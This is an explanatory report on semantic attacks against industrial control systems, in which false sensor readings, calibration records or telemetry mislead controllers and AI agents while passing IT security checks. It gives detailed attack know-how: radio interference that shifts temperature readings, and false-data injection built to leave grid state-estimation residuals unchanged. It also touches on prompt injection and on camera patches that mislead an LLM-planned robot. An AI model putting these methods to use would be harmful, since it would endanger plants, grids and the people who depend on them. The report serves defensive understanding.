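# Semantic attacks on industrial systems: false sensor and process data that pass IT security checks

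## What a semantic attack is and why IT security checks do not see it

A semantic attack makes an industrial system act on false information about the physical world, without breaking or taking over its controller. The controller works normally, but with a wrong temperature, an altered forecast or a changed model setting. For example, a refrigeration plant might switch off because its readings show a cold room when the room is warm. Network security products find nothing wrong with the harmful command because it comes from an authorised machine whose software is intact.

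Such an attack targets reality data, a useful name for everything a system uses to represent the physical world: readings, records, forecasts and model settings.

### The control loop

Most industrial processes run on a control loop like the one in a cold room. A sensor turns the air temperature into an electrical signal, and a converter turns the signal into a number. A controller compares the number with the setpoint, which is the target temperature, and works out a command. The command starts or stops a compressor, which changes the air temperature, and the sensor measures again.

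In many plants the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives valves, motors and other equipment. Operators monitor and control the whole plant through a layer of software above the PLCs called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). For example, a PLC might hold the flow of cooling water at a setpoint that an operator changes through SCADA. An AI agent, which is an AI system that reads data, chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, can take over part of the operator's work in this upper layer. It might use the day's electricity prices and telemetry, the measurements that equipment sends to a remote system, to choose when the compressors run.

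A little notation helps. Call the true temperature *x*, the reading *y*, the setpoint *r* and the command *u*. The controller computes

*u* = *f*(*y*, *r*)

and the true temperature *x* appears nowhere in the formula. The loop works only as long as *y* stays close to *x*. Someone who wants a different command could rewrite the controller's program, which is *f*, or forge *u* on its way to the compressor. A semantic attack leaves both alone and changes *y*, or some other piece of reality data that feeds *f*.

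Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes. Information technology (IT) stores, processes and moves information, such as email, payroll and customer databases. Plants used to run OT on their vendors' own hardware, with no connection to outside networks. Companies then adopted Ethernet, internet protocols and ordinary commercial computers on the factory floor, which connected OT to the corporate network and brought in the IT department's security tools. Those tools were developed to protect data from being stolen, scrambled or deleted. OT data also represent physical conditions, such as the temperature of stored meat, which thaws at the same speed whatever temperature the database records.

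### Libicki's definition

The idea of a semantic attack comes from military theory. In *What Is Information Warfare?*, an essay for the US National Defense University, Libicki (1995) divided attacks on civilian computer systems into three levels. Physical attacks strike the machines. Libicki noted that one could disable some big Wall Street computers by attacking the small computers that run their air-conditioning, which is an attack on a control loop. Syntactic attacks affect the movement of bits and include most of what people call hacking. Semantic attacks affect the meaning of what computers receive from elsewhere.

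Hacking, as Libicki described it, makes systems fail and stop. A system under semantic attack keeps running and appears to be running correctly, but it gives answers "at variance with reality". This appearance is part of the definition, so an attack that makes the system look faulty has failed. In an industrial system, the "answer" is usually a command to equipment, so a wrong answer affects the physical process.

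Libicki's industrial example was a nuclear power system that monitors seismic activity. If someone can fool the seismic sensors, the plant shuts down for an earthquake that is not happening, and the false alarm results in lost electricity. The same principle covers a suppressed alarm, where the ground shakes but the readings stay flat, and the harm could be far greater. Libicki proposed two safeguards: sensors that are redundant in type and location, and a wise division of decision-making between humans and machines. He also imagined systems that learn from their surroundings, such as a health server that polls doctors and constantly recomputes which drugs work. Feeding it bad case histories would make it recommend the wrong drug, an attack that machine-learning researchers would now call data poisoning.

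He did not think this was urgent. He classed semantic attacks as cyberwarfare, which he considered "by far the most fictitious" of his seven forms of information warfare, and his summary table lists their effectiveness as "Too soon to tell". Few servers of the kind he imagined existed. By the time they did, he expected designers to have safeguards ready, with digital signatures to guard against forged input and human oversight to catch false data that gets past a machine but looks wrong to a person.

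Only part of that forecast has held up. Systems that act on sensor data and learn from it are no longer rare, and an operator who hands a decision to an agent gives up at least some of the human check on it. Signatures, as Libicki described them, ensure that a sensor's readings come from a sensor, but those readings can still be wrong. According to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*, the security company Dragos reported in 2026 that several threat groups now map control loops and learn how to disrupt physical processes, whereas intruders had long limited themselves to reconnaissance. This is evidence that these groups are preparing for physical disruption, though not necessarily through false data. An attacker would also need to map the control loops to plan a convincing false reading.

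In the later book *Conquest in Cyberspace*, Libicki wrote that intruders might steal information; worse, they can make systems malfunction; worst, they could inject false information that distorts what users think they are learning.

### Other uses of the term

The phrase has since picked up other meanings, and a reader who searches for it will mostly find those.

The best-known definition comes from the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2000), who adopted Libicki's levels, with credit, and described semantic attacks as attacks on the way humans assign meaning to content. His example was a forged press release from August 2000 claiming that the chief executive of the company Emulex had resigned. Internet Wire, a distribution service, posted it without checking, news services repeated it, and Emulex's share price fell from $113 to $43 before anyone exposed the hoax. Because the victims are readers,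 this sense of the term is closer to disinformation than to process control.

Schneier also argued that false input does more damage to a computer than to a person, because a computer accepts a narrow range of input and cannot demand the corroboration that people look for by instinct. He noted that the people who lost most in the Emulex hoax were those with preprogrammed sell orders. He asked whether someone could fool process-control computers by falsifying their inputs, and he warned against dismissing the problem as one that signatures, authentication or integrity checks would solve. On these points his essay and Libicki's describe the same thing.

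In October 2025, Schneier returned to the subject with Barath Raghavan in *Agentic AI’s OODA Loop Problem*, published on Schneier on Security. They describe AI agents using a framework from fighter-pilot training, the loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and list sensor spoofing among the risks to the observing step. An AI system has to compress the world into a form the model can process, so adversaries can "attack the map" without changing the world itself. Most of the examples concern web pages and documents, but the same idea applies to a temperature reading.

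In machine learning, the term "semantic attack" has a different meaning. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Ivezic, 2026) explains it with a face recognition system that identifies the wrong person after someone changes the hair colour in a photograph, although any human still recognises the face. Researchers call this a semantic adversarial example because the change preserves the meaning for a human observer but alters the model's output. This is nearly the reverse of Libicki's case, because the model misidentifies a photograph that still shows who the person is, whereas the cold-room controller correctly processes a wrong number. A more robust model would therefore help with the photograph but do little for the cold room.

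Some defensive tools that monitor industrial networks are also called "semantic" because they decode traffic down to its process content, such as which valve a message concerns and what value it sets. The rest of this report uses "semantic attack" in Libicki's sense, applied to the control loop.

### What the usual controls verify

A well-run company protects its network with several kinds of check, and each has a precise job.

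| Control | What it verifies |
|---|---|
| Authentication | The sender is the device, person or program it claims to be |
| Authorisation | The sender has permission for this action |
| Encryption | Nobody without the key can read the message on its way |
| Message integrity | Nobody has altered the message since the sender produced it |
| Protocol inspection | The message has a valid form, with known commands and the right type of value in each field |
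| Malware scanning | The machine carries no code that the scanner recognises as malicious |

Every row concerns a sender, a message or a machine. A reading such as "−24 °C" is true only if it matches the world outside the network, in this case the temperature of a room, and the message contains nothing a program could use to check that.

Network controls can check a reading only once it is in a message, but it can go wrong before then. *Attacks on analog sensors in OT*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), describes how researchers gained some control over the output voltage of the amplifier between a sensor and its converter, and so shifted the reading. The new values were close to the old ones, and PLCs and operator displays accepted them as legitimate. INCIBE calls such values "valid (but not correct)". A network monitoring device could not detect the change because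 it happened before the signal became a network packet, and encrypting that packet would only have protected the wrong value in transit.

These security controls work as their designers intended. The designers left it to the engineers who install and calibrate instruments to ensure that measurements are true. *AI in Manufacturing Introduces a New Risk*, from the trade site IIoT World, similarly calls access control, encryption and segmentation (splitting a network into zones and controlling traffic between them) necessary but insufficient for AI whose behaviour depends on data over time. Validating data and deciding when to overrule a model fall somewhere between cybersecurity, operations and engineering, so they are easy to overlook.

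### An invented example: the frozen-food store

This example and its numbers are invented. A frozen-food warehouse must keep its air at or below −18 °C, so the setpoint is −24 °C to leave a margin. Electricity is expensive in the evening, so the company lets an AI agent switch the compressors off for a few hours, but only if the predicted temperature at the end of the pause is still at or below −18 °C. The agent estimates that the warehouse warms by 1 °C an hour without cooling.

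Somebody has tampered with the sensor, which now reads 7 °C too low. The controller keeps cooling until the reading is −24 °C and holds it there, which keeps the air at −17 °C. The store is already one degree too warm, but every display shows the temperature exactly at the setpoint.

In the evening the price rises, and the agent considers a pause of three hours:

- With the reading: −24 + 3 = −21 °C, which is below the limit, so the agent may pause.
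- With the true value: −17 + 3 = −14 °C, four degrees above the limit. The store should be cooling at full power.

The agent calculates correctly, follows its rule and sends the command to switch off. The size of the sensor error does not affect the test, because the loop holds the reading at −24 °C regardless. An error of more than 3 °C puts the food over its limit by the end of the pause.

Now follow the reading and the command through the controls.

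The reading and the command both pass authentication because they come from the store's own sensor and the store's own agent, each with its proper credentials. The command also passes authorisation because the company gave the agent permission to switch compressors off at expensive hours, and this is an expensive hour. The connection is encrypted, and no outsider reads or alters anything on it. The integrity check passes because what arrived is identical to what the sender produced, and the sensor did produce "−24".

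Protocol inspection finds a temperature in the temperature field, a number of the right type, and a switch-off command that the compressor controller supports. A malware scan of the agent's server finds nothing because the server has no malware on it, and the agent's code and model are unchanged.

The compressors therefore stop, and three hours later the reading has risen to −21 °C, as the agent predicted. The log shows an ordinary evening with a lower electricity bill, and an auditor reading it would find a series of correct decisions. To find the error, someone would have to measure the temperature inside the store with a separate thermometer.

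### Stolen credentials, prompt injection and broken sensors

The compressors in that store could also stop for other reasons, and the remedy depends on which one it was.

An attacker with the agent's password could simply send the switch-off command. Libicki described a similar case, in which a hacker gets into a refinery's system and commands a valve to stay open, but he discussed it under hacking. Abuse of valid accounts made up 30% of all incidents in 2025, according to a figure from IBM's X-Force security team relayed by the Cloud Security Alliance. A command sent with a stolen password can pass the same checks as the agent's own command, so the two may look alike from the network, but in a semantic attack the agent itself chooses the action. Cancelling the stolen password ends the first kind of attack. In the invented store, cancelling the agent's credentials would stop the agent but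 leave the reading at −24 °C, and the next controller or night manager to rely on it would make the same mistake. An intruder can also combine the two by using a stolen account to alter reality data, so that an ordinary break-in has a semantic consequence.

Prompt injection is an attack on language models in which text that should be data works as an instruction. Schneier on Security explains that a model mixes untrusted input with trusted instructions and confuses the two. Ivezic distinguishes semantic adversarial examples from injection by whether the input works as an instruction, and the same test applies to semantic attacks in Libicki's sense. The reading "−24 °C" is a false statement about the store and contains no instruction. An agent that also reads free text, such as maintenance notes, is open to both attacks, since a note can contain a false statement or a hidden instruction.

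Accidental sensor faults are the hardest to distinguish from attacks, because the two may look identical from inside the control loop. The sensor reading is *y* = *x* + *e*, where *x* is the true value and *e* is the error. The controller's formula uses *y* but contains no information about where *e* came from. A sensor that has drifted by seven degrees with age, or one that an installer mounted in the cold draught of the cooling unit, leads the agent to the same pause, and the food reaches the same −14 °C. A false reading can therefore cause harm without an attacker, and does not by itself prove that there was an attack.

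An attacker can choose the direction, size and timing of a sensor error, and can try to alter a second sensor so that it agrees with the first. Ordinary drift is unrelated to electricity prices, and ageing sensors seldom develop the same error together at a critical moment. Protection against faults, such as a spare sensor, therefore helps against attacks but is not enough on its own. Since faults also cause false readings, a plant has good reason to check its readings even if it doubts that anyone would attack it.

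### What IT controls still prevent

IT security still matters, because many of the routes for false data pass through networks, accounts and computers that ordinary controls protect well.

According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and federal partners have tracked a group that they believe is affiliated with Iran. Since at least March 2026, the group has reached PLCs in US government facilities, water systems and the energy sector. The intruders did not need a software flaw, because the controllers were reachable from outside and accepted connections from the vendor's ordinary configuration software. The FBI found that the intruders had copied project files and manipulated data on operators' displays, which is a clear case of false reality data. The usual advice to keep controllers off the open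 internet and authenticate whoever connects would have helped a lot here.

Smart Industry's *Attack chain glue*, a trade article on AI-driven attacks against manufacturers, likewise counts least-privilege access (giving each account only the permissions it needs), segmentation and credential management among the most effective ways to interrupt an attack. Each extra checkpoint is another obstacle for the attacker and another chance for the defender to notice the attack.

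How much this helps depends on where the data is falsified. In the frozen-food store, an integrity check would catch someone who changed the reading between the sensor and the agent, and segmentation might keep that person off the network altogether. A locked warehouse door protects better than either measure against someone trying to tamper with the sensor itself.

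## Where false data enter an industrial system

A temperature reading from a cold room passes through a probe, a wire, a controller, a gateway and usually a database before an AI agent uses it to make a decision, and it can become false at any of these points. Near the sensor, an attacker has to be in the building or just outside it, and can usually change only a few readings. Further along, the attacker can work from another country and change thousands, but ordinary IT controls also begin to apply there.

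### The sensor's surroundings

A sensor measures conditions only where it sits, so a thermometer in a cooling unit's draught reads colder than the rest of the room. An attacker can cause the same error by chilling the air around a probe or moving the probe to a colder shelf. The probe would still pass any calibration test, because it is working correctly.

Cameras measure at a distance, so an attacker can falsify their data by changing something in view. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) lists ways to attack a ground robot whose plans come from a large language model. A printed patch or a projected light in front of the camera can give the planner a false description of the scene, and the attacker needs no account on any computer. Each chain of steps in this threat analysis rests on at least one published attack, but nobody ran a whole chain on a robot.

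IT controls don't apply at this point because there is no data yet to protect. The useful protections are a locked door, a tamper-evident housing, and a second sensor elsewhere in the room. Tampering at one spot changes only the one or few readings taken there.

### The sensing element and its wiring

An amplifier enlarges a temperature sensor's very small voltage before conversion. The wires and metal traces in between also act as unintended antennas (*Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, 2026), so they pick up radio energy along with the signal.

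Radio interference alternates far too fast for a thermometer to follow, and one would expect it to average out to zero. It doesn't, because an amplifier's transistors do not respond in exact proportion to their input. Part of the response grows with the square of the input, and the square of a wave has a constant part:

(*V* cos *ωt*)² = *V*²/2 + (*V*²/2) cos 2*ωt*

Filters remove the second term, which alternates faster than the original wave. The first term is steady, and it adds to the sensor's own voltage as if the temperature had changed. Engineers call this effect rectification. Because the steady term grows with *V*², and therefore with the power of the interference, an attacker who controls that power can control the size of the error.

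*Trick or Heat* (Tu, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) tested this on ten devices: an infant incubator, two thermometers of the kind that monitor vaccines, a laboratory oven, a combined laboratory refrigerator and incubator, a thermal test chamber, a 3D printer and three consumer temperature controllers. The attacker could not touch any device's hardware or software. From 10 cm away, the attack raised the infant incubator's reading by up to 58.4 °C or lowered it by up to 15.9 °C. From one metre the range was +8.5 to −4.3 °C, and from two metres +4.2 to −1.8 °C. Metal casings weakened the attack considerably. The test chamber's reading moved by only about 3 °C either way, even at 10 cm.

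A change of a few degrees is enough to make an incubator dangerous. In one test, the control loop responded to the false reading by heating the cabin to 38.5 °C in less than ten minutes. In another, it cooled the cabin to 29 °C. No temperature alarm sounded in either test. One of the alarms compares the skin-temperature reading with the preset value, but the control loop keeps those two values close together. Nurses also take a baby's temperature by hand, but usually only every four hours, which is far too infrequent to catch a change that takes ten minutes.

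Tu and colleagues estimated their longest attack distance, although *Environmental Rate Manipulation Attacks on Power Grid Security* (2025) cites it as a demonstrated range of up to 16 metres. Some distances exceeded the size of their room, so they calculated them by assuming that the error falls with the square of the distance. They had raised one controller's reading by 32.9 °C from two metres, and on that assumption the error would shrink to 0.5 °C at 2 × √(32.9 / 0.5) ≈ 16.2 metres. The assumption is rough, since doubling the distance to the incubator from one metre to two halved the upward error instead of quartering it. They did measure a large error directly at a shorter distance, when an attack from three metres away made an unshielded sensor on the bench read about 56 °C too low.

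Whether a device is vulnerable depends more on its circuit than on its type of sensor. In a bench test, radio waves produced no stable error in a platinum resistance sensor, yet the controller that was off by 32.9 °C uses the same type. Extra sensors may not help. The test chamber has two in different places, one behind an inner metal panel, and the interference shifted both readings in a similar way at the same time.

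As a defence, Tu and colleagues proposed placing a small radio receiver beside the sensor circuit to detect interference in the frequency range that affects the amplifier. If it detects any, the system can stop relying on the sensor reading and switch to a safe mode. They simulated the design and built a proof of concept that detected an attack signal from three metres away. They also suggested using the measured interference to calculate the error and subtract it from the reading, but did not demonstrate this.

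Later work extended the attack to other equipment. *ReThink* (2024) interfered with the voltage and current sensors inside five commercial solar inverters, the devices that convert a panel's direct current to the grid's alternating current, and repeated the test in a working microgrid. From 1 to 1.5 metres away, the interference produced false measurements that could shut an inverter down, reduce its output or physically damage it. *PowerRadio* (2024) sent the interference through shared power cables, which got past metal enclosures and worked from up to 15 metres away. The 2025 paper on rate manipulation describes a malicious circuit, hidden in a device, that stays dormant until it is triggered by a false sensor reading that changes at a particular speed.

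Some recent results are closer to jamming than to deception. *GhostTac* (2026) aimed interference at the touch sensors of a commercial robot hand. Their readings jumped to 65,535 grams, the largest number that 16 bits can hold, and then stuck at zero until someone restarted the hardware. An operator would recognise the 65,535 reading as a fault. *Hierarchical Sensor-Spoofing Defence Framework for Networked DC Microgrids via Cyber-Physical Coordination* (2026) models the harder case, in which an attacker biases voltage and current sensors together so that their false readings agree.

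All of these examples come from experiments or models. An attacker with longer access could also insert a small device into the cable between sensor and computer, which Nagaraja and colleagues note would require no software privileges. Encryption and authentication are applied only after the data have been changed in these ways, so protection depends on shielding, filters and distance.

### Field protocols without authentication

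The converted reading travels to the PLC and on to SCADA in a field protocol, a set of message rules that industrial devices share. To falsify the reading at this stage, an attacker needs access to the plant's own network. IT systems guard against this with authentication and message integrity checks, but most field protocols have neither. Dale Peterson, who writes on industrial security, estimates in *OT Is the Venice of Security Infrastructure* (2025) that over 90% of the protocols for PLCs and similar devices lack cryptographic authentication. Their designers left it out intentionally. Such a device will accept a well-formed command from anyone on the network.

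Readings have the same weakness. In guidance published on 10 February 2026 and quoted by MeriTalk, CISA warns that intruders can impersonate a device or modify a message in transit. Secure versions of industrial protocols have existed for more than twenty years, but few plants use them. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* lists cost and the fear of interrupting production among the reasons. A plant can instead keep the old protocol and add a gateway that authenticates traffic between network zones, but traffic beyond the gateway remains unprotected.

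Joe Weiss, a control engineer who started with nuclear plant instruments in the 1970s, has argued for years that the gap matters most at the sensors. In Control Global's *The unaddressed cyber frontier* (2025), he points out that network security begins at the level of the SCADA computers, while everything above a sensor treats its signal as completely trustworthy. If the signal is wrong, the "secure" data that depend on it are wrong too. In public comments to the US Secretary of Energy, Weiss (2021) reported that a pressure transmitter had failed 69 of 138 security requirements. He asks only that authentication confirm that a measurement came from the sensor.

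Peterson (2018), in *Two Real Questions on the Weissian Crusade*, accepted that sensors have no security but disputed that securing them should be a priority. Most sensors sit deep in a plant, connected to a controller by a serial cable. An intruder who can reach a sensor through the network may not need to attack it, and securing the sensor might not stop someone who can tamper with it by hand. Peterson agreed that the risk rises once a sensor has its own network address, and he asked what it would cost to secure the huge number of old sensors. In a later exchange, quoted in Control Global's *IEEE paper on process sensor monitoring*, he still said no when asked whether sensor authentication should be a priority for the next one to three years.

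Weiss replied in Control Global that Peterson was picturing one sensor with one false value. Many plants have an asset-management system, which records the settings and condition of their instruments and connects to all the sensors. Weiss considers these systems insecure and cites a Russian demonstration of access to every sensor in one of them.

The cases Weiss describes in detail in his 2025 article are accidents. In nuclear plants, the wrong type of vibration sensor failed to detect cracks in pump shafts. At a large factory in 2022, the operators' displays looked normal while the raw signals showed failed sensors and misconfigured valves. Operators can evidently run a plant on false readings for a long time without noticing, but these accidents are weak evidence that attackers choose to falsify sensor data. Peterson's argument applies best to an intruder who wants to break something, since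 a controller is the better target for that. It is weaker for an intruder who wants operators and agents to carry on as usual, because the false reading is then the aim, and an asset-management system gives access to thousands of sensors in one place.

### Gateways, historians and vendor clouds

A gateway collects readings from many devices and passes them to another network. In a solar installation, a data logger does this. Bitdefender's *60 Hurts per Second* describes the logger as recording figures such as power output, voltage and current and transmitting them for remote monitoring. A historian is a database that stores a plant's measurements over time. Anyone who controls one of these systems can alter many readings at once. In a historian, they can also alter the past readings used to make forecasts.

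The best-documented example of the possible scale comes from solar power. *SUN:DOWN* (2025), by the security company Forescout, examined six of the largest inverter makers and found 46 new vulnerabilities in the products and platforms of three: 30 at Growatt, 15 at Sungrow and one at SMA. The SMA flaw let an attacker run programs on the company's cloud platform. Attackers could take over Growatt customers' accounts, and through them their devices, using the cloud alone. They could also combine several Sungrow flaws to take over the communication units that connect inverters to the internet. The researchers found no significant weaknesses at the other three makers, but they spent limited time on each and do not conclude that those products are safer. Forescout says the three affected companies have fixed the flaws.

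The danger comes from the number of devices connected to one platform. Forescout cites earlier research that control over 4.5 GW would push the European grid's frequency down to 49 Hz, the point at which operators must start disconnecting customers. Europe has about 270 GW of solar capacity, so an attacker would need to control less than 2% of it at full output. The attacker would need a larger share on a cloudy day and could achieve nothing at night. According to the full report, the cloud flaws alone do not automatically give full control of inverters. Large solar farms, which often run from a utility's own control centre, are less likely to depend on a manufacturer's cloud.

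Forescout described a scenario of hijacked commands and did not falsify any readings, but the platforms that carry commands to the devices also carry measurements back to the owners. One of the Sungrow flaws was that the phone app and the cloud exchanged device telemetry using fixed, built-in credentials. An attacker who controls such a platform could plausibly show false output readings to thousands of owners or their AI agents, though this remains hypothetical. In September 2024, hacktivists claimed to have reached the solar monitoring dashboards of 22 customers of the Lithuanian energy company Ignitis. According to a public account cited in the report, they used valid credentials stolen with malware on customers' computers or phones.

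Passwords, access rights, encryption and timely updates work at this entry point, and they would have stopped much of what Forescout describes. They do not catch an intruder with a valid account, and they cannot correct a reading that was already false when it arrived. The plant also depends on systems it does not run. Hatami, Pham and colleagues (2026) warn in *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* that an agent may call tools on external servers whose security its operator cannot control. A weather or price forecast can come from such a server.

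### Records that give a number its meaning

A number from a sensor is meaningless without a record of what it measures, in which unit, where and when. An attacker can falsify the data by changing this record, without changing the number.

Calibration is the simplest case. A controller or transmitter turns a raw signal *s* into a reading with two stored constants:

*y* = *a* · *s* + *b*

If someone lowers *b* by 7, the system reports a room at −17 °C as −24 °C. The error is the same as in the hypothetical frozen-food store, but here the sensor works properly and its signal is accurate.

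Wrong units and labels can do as much damage. A display that shows −11 means the food is seven degrees over its limit if the unit is Celsius, but almost exactly at the −24 °C setpoint if it is Fahrenheit. If the labels of two rooms are swapped, an agent may switch off the cooling in the wrong one. A grid operator has the same problem when a record lists a meter under the wrong phase. A wrong clock attaches a correct temperature to the wrong hour, so an agent can end up planning tonight's cooling pause from a reading taken before the doors stood open all afternoon.

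Sensors also have settings, including span, range and damping, that a technician's handheld calibrator can change with little security to prevent it, according to Control Global. Damping smooths rapid changes in a signal, and too much of it makes a sharp rise look slow and small.

To change such a record, an attacker needs that handheld tool, an engineer's account or access to the asset-management system. Access rights and change logs apply, but a logged change to *b* under an authorised technician's name looks like any other recalibration. An altered record affects every later reading from that sensor, and one edit to a shared template or table of names can affect every device that uses it.

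### What a digital signature proves

Signatures are the usual answer to forged data, so it matters what they establish. A device that signs its readings holds a private key, a long secret number that no other device has. Call the message *m*. It contains the reading and, in a good design, the device's name and the time. The device computes a signature and sends it along:

*σ* = Sign(private key, *m*)

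Anyone with the matching public key can then run Verify(public key, *m*, *σ*). The check succeeds only if somebody signed exactly this message with the private key. If the private key is still secret, a successful check proves that the reading came from that device and that nobody has changed it since it was signed.

The signature is calculated from the reading *y*, not the true value *x*, so a valid signature doesn't show that the reading matches the temperature of the room. If radio interference caused an incubator sensor to give a false reading, the sensor would sign it, and the reading would pass every check along the way.

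Signatures work well against forged messages on the field network, but at a gateway their protection depends on who signs. If the sensor signs and the agent checks, the gateway cannot alter anything unnoticed. If the sensor is too old to sign and the gateway signs for it, the cable between them stays unprotected. When a cloud service averages a hundred signed readings, none of their signatures covers the average. An old reading's signature also remains valid, so the receiver has to check the time inside the message. Unless the calibration constants and labels are signed too, a change to them can alter what a signed number means.

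Provenance records keep the history of a piece of data as well as its source. Hatami and colleagues describe a standard for images, sound and video that cryptographically binds a file's origin and editing history to it. An investigator could use a similar record to see which devices and programs handled a reading, and so where to look for the error. If the interference reached the first sensor in the chain, though, the reading would be false from the start, even if the record of its handling was complete and accurate.

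### The five entry points compared

| Entry point | What the attacker must reach | IT control that applies | What it misses | Readings changed at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surroundings of the sensor | The spot where the sensor sits, or the scene in front of a camera | None; locks and tamper-evident housings help | A correct measurement of the wrong thing | One or a few |
| Sensing element and wiring | A position near the device, a shared power cable or the sensor cable | None before the converter; shielding and filters help | Any change to the signal before it becomes a number | One, or all the sensors close together |
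| Field protocol | The plant's own network | Authentication, message integrity, segmentation | Old devices that support neither, and traffic beyond a protective gateway | Those on the same network segment |
| Gateway, historian or vendor cloud | An account, a software flaw or the vendor's platform | Access rights, encryption, updates | Valid stolen accounts, and readings that were false on arrival | Thousands |
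| Calibration, units, labels, clock and settings | A technician's tool, an engineer's account or the asset-management system | Access rights, change logs, file integrity | A wrong entry from an authorised account | Every later reading from one sensor, or thousands through a shared template |

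## How false readings pass plausibility checks

A program that can't verify a reading can still check whether it is plausible by comparing it with fixed limits, other readings or a model of the process. These checks catch many broken sensors and careless attacks, but an attacker who understands the check and controls enough of its input data can choose false readings that pass.

### Range and rate checks

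The simplest plausibility check tests whether a reading falls between two limits. If a cold store's controller accepts only readings between −40 °C and +40 °C, it rejects the extreme values that a broken wire can produce. A range check would also have caught the robot hand's reading of 65,535 grams. But a range check accepts the false reading of −24 °C in the frozen-food store, because the store is supposed to be at that temperature.

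A rate check limits how far a reading may move from one sample to the next:

|*y*ₖ − *y*ₖ₋₁| ≤ *d*

Here *k* counts the samples and *d* is the largest change the engineers consider possible. A room full of frozen food can't cool by 7 °C in ten minutes, so a sudden error of that size fails the check. But if the limit is 0.5 °C in ten minutes and the attacker adds only 0.1 °C of error every ten minutes, each step stays well below the limit and the error reaches 7 °C in just under twelve hours.

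Both checks treat each sensor on its own. A stronger check uses the physical relations between quantities. Power that flows into a junction has to flow out, and water that leaves one tank has to arrive somewhere. If a set of readings breaks such a relation, at least one of them is wrong.

### State estimation in a power grid

Power grids have a well-developed plausibility check. A grid's control centre receives readings from meters on the lines and at the buses, the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect. The readings are noisy, and there are more of them than necessary. State estimation combines them into the most likely condition of the whole grid, and operators use the result to decide, for example, whether to raise a generator's output.

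In the simplest model, the unknown state is the voltage angle at each bus, a measure of how far the alternating voltage there runs ahead of or behind a reference point. The power on a line is then proportional to the difference between the angles at its two ends. Engineers call this the DC model, although it describes an alternating-current grid. It makes every reading a sum of state variables multiplied by known constants:

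*z* = *Hx* + *e*

Here *z* is the list of *m* readings, *x* is the list of *n* state variables, and *e* is the list of the meters' errors. *H* is a table of constants that depends on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines.

The control centre cannot observe *x*, so it computes an estimate x̂ that fits the readings as closely as possible. "Closely" means the smallest sum of squared differences, with more weight on the more accurate meters:

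x̂ = (*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*Wz*

*W* gives each meter a weight of 1/*σ*², where *σ* is the typical size of its error. The residual is what remains unexplained:

*r* = *z* − *H*x̂

Bad-data detection squares each meter's residual, divides it by *σ*² and adds up the results. If the meters have only ordinary random errors, this score follows a chi-square distribution with *m* − *n* degrees of freedom. An operator who accepts a false alarm in 1% of tests sets the threshold at the score that random errors exceed 1% of the time, and treats any higher score as a sign of bad data.

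There are *m* − *n* spare readings. If there were none, every set of readings would fit some state perfectly, so the residual would always be zero.

### A worked example with three meters

A simple example system has two unknowns, *x*₁ and *x*₂. Meter 1 reads *x*₁, meter 2 reads *x*₂ and meter 3 reads the difference *x*₁ − *x*₂, as a meter on a line between two buses would. The true values are 5, 2 and 3, and each meter has a typical error of 0.1. In this example, the meters happen to read exactly right before the attack, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

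There is one spare reading, so the 1% threshold is 6.6.

| Readings of meters 1, 2 and 3 | Estimate of *x*₁ and *x*₂ | Squared residual | Score in units of noise variance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 3 (true) | 5 and 2 | 0 | 0 | Passes |
| 5, 3, 3 (meter 2 raised by 1) | 5.33 and 2.67 | 1/3 | 33 | Alarm |
| 5, 3, 2 (meter 3 lowered to match) | 5 and 3 | 0 | 0 | Passes |

When the attacker raises only meter 2, no pair of values fits all three readings. Least squares spreads the mismatch evenly, so each meter has a residual of 0.33, positive or negative. The score is five times the threshold, so the operator knows something is wrong but can't tell which meter is wrong, because all three residuals are the same size.

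When the attacker also lowers meter 3 by 1, the contradiction disappears. The estimate of *x*₂ is wrong by one unit, but the score is as low as it can be, so changing two meters is safer for the attacker than changing one.

For these three meters, the squared residual simplifies to

(*z*₁ − *z*₂ − *z*₃)² / 3

so the whole test comes down to whether *z*₃ equals *z*₁ − *z*₂. Any false readings that satisfy this equation pass, however far they are from the truth.

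### Errors that leave the residual unchanged

Engineers had known for decades that bad readings could be correlated, and had developed methods to find and remove groups of them. These methods all detect bad data by looking for a large residual, but Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) showed in *False data injection attacks against state estimation in electric power grids* that an attacker can add errors of any size without changing the residual.

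The proof takes two lines. Choose any error *c* to put into the estimate, and add *a* = *Hc* to the readings. The new estimate is

(*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*W*(*z* + *Hc*) = x̂ + *c*

because (*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*WH* cancels to leave *c* by itself. The new residual is

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(x̂ + *c*) = *z* − *H*x̂

which is the old residual. In the three-meter example *c* is (0, 1), so *Hc* is (0, 1, −1), and these are the changes in the last row of the table.

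The attack passes the test because *z* + *Hc* is what uncompromised meters would have shown if the true state had been *x* + *c*. The test checks whether the readings fit some possible state of the grid, and the attacker's readings fit a different possible state just as well as the original readings fit the true one. Random meter noise stays in the readings and produces the same residual as before, so the alarm goes off exactly as often as it would have without an attack.

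Mohammad (2018) repeated the comparison in *Smart False Data Injection attacks against State Estimation in Power Grid*, on a simulated grid with five buses and six line meters. A random error failed both the chi-square test and a second common test, which checks the largest single residual. An error of the form *Hc* passed both at a 99% confidence level. In another simulation, false readings made one line appear congested, so an expensive generator had to run. The price of electricity at one bus rose from $15 to $32.88 per megawatt-hour.

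### What the attacker must know and control

The theorem assumes that the attacker knows *H* and can change the reading of every meter whose entry in *Hc* is not zero. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) examined both assumptions in a longer version of the paper.

*H* changes whenever a line goes out of service, which happens daily because of maintenance and unplanned faults. The current version is normally available only in the control centre, where utilities restrict access. Many of the meters are in locked and fenced substations. An attacker could change the readings without entering a substation by altering them between the meter and the estimator, for example in the gateways and databases described in the previous section.

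An attacker can sometimes succeed by controlling only a few meters. In a standard simulated grid with 300 buses and 1,122 meters, an attacker needed only 10 meters in most cases to put a chosen error into one state variable, and could introduce some undetected error with four. So few are needed because each bus connects to only a few others, so a change at one bus affects few readings.

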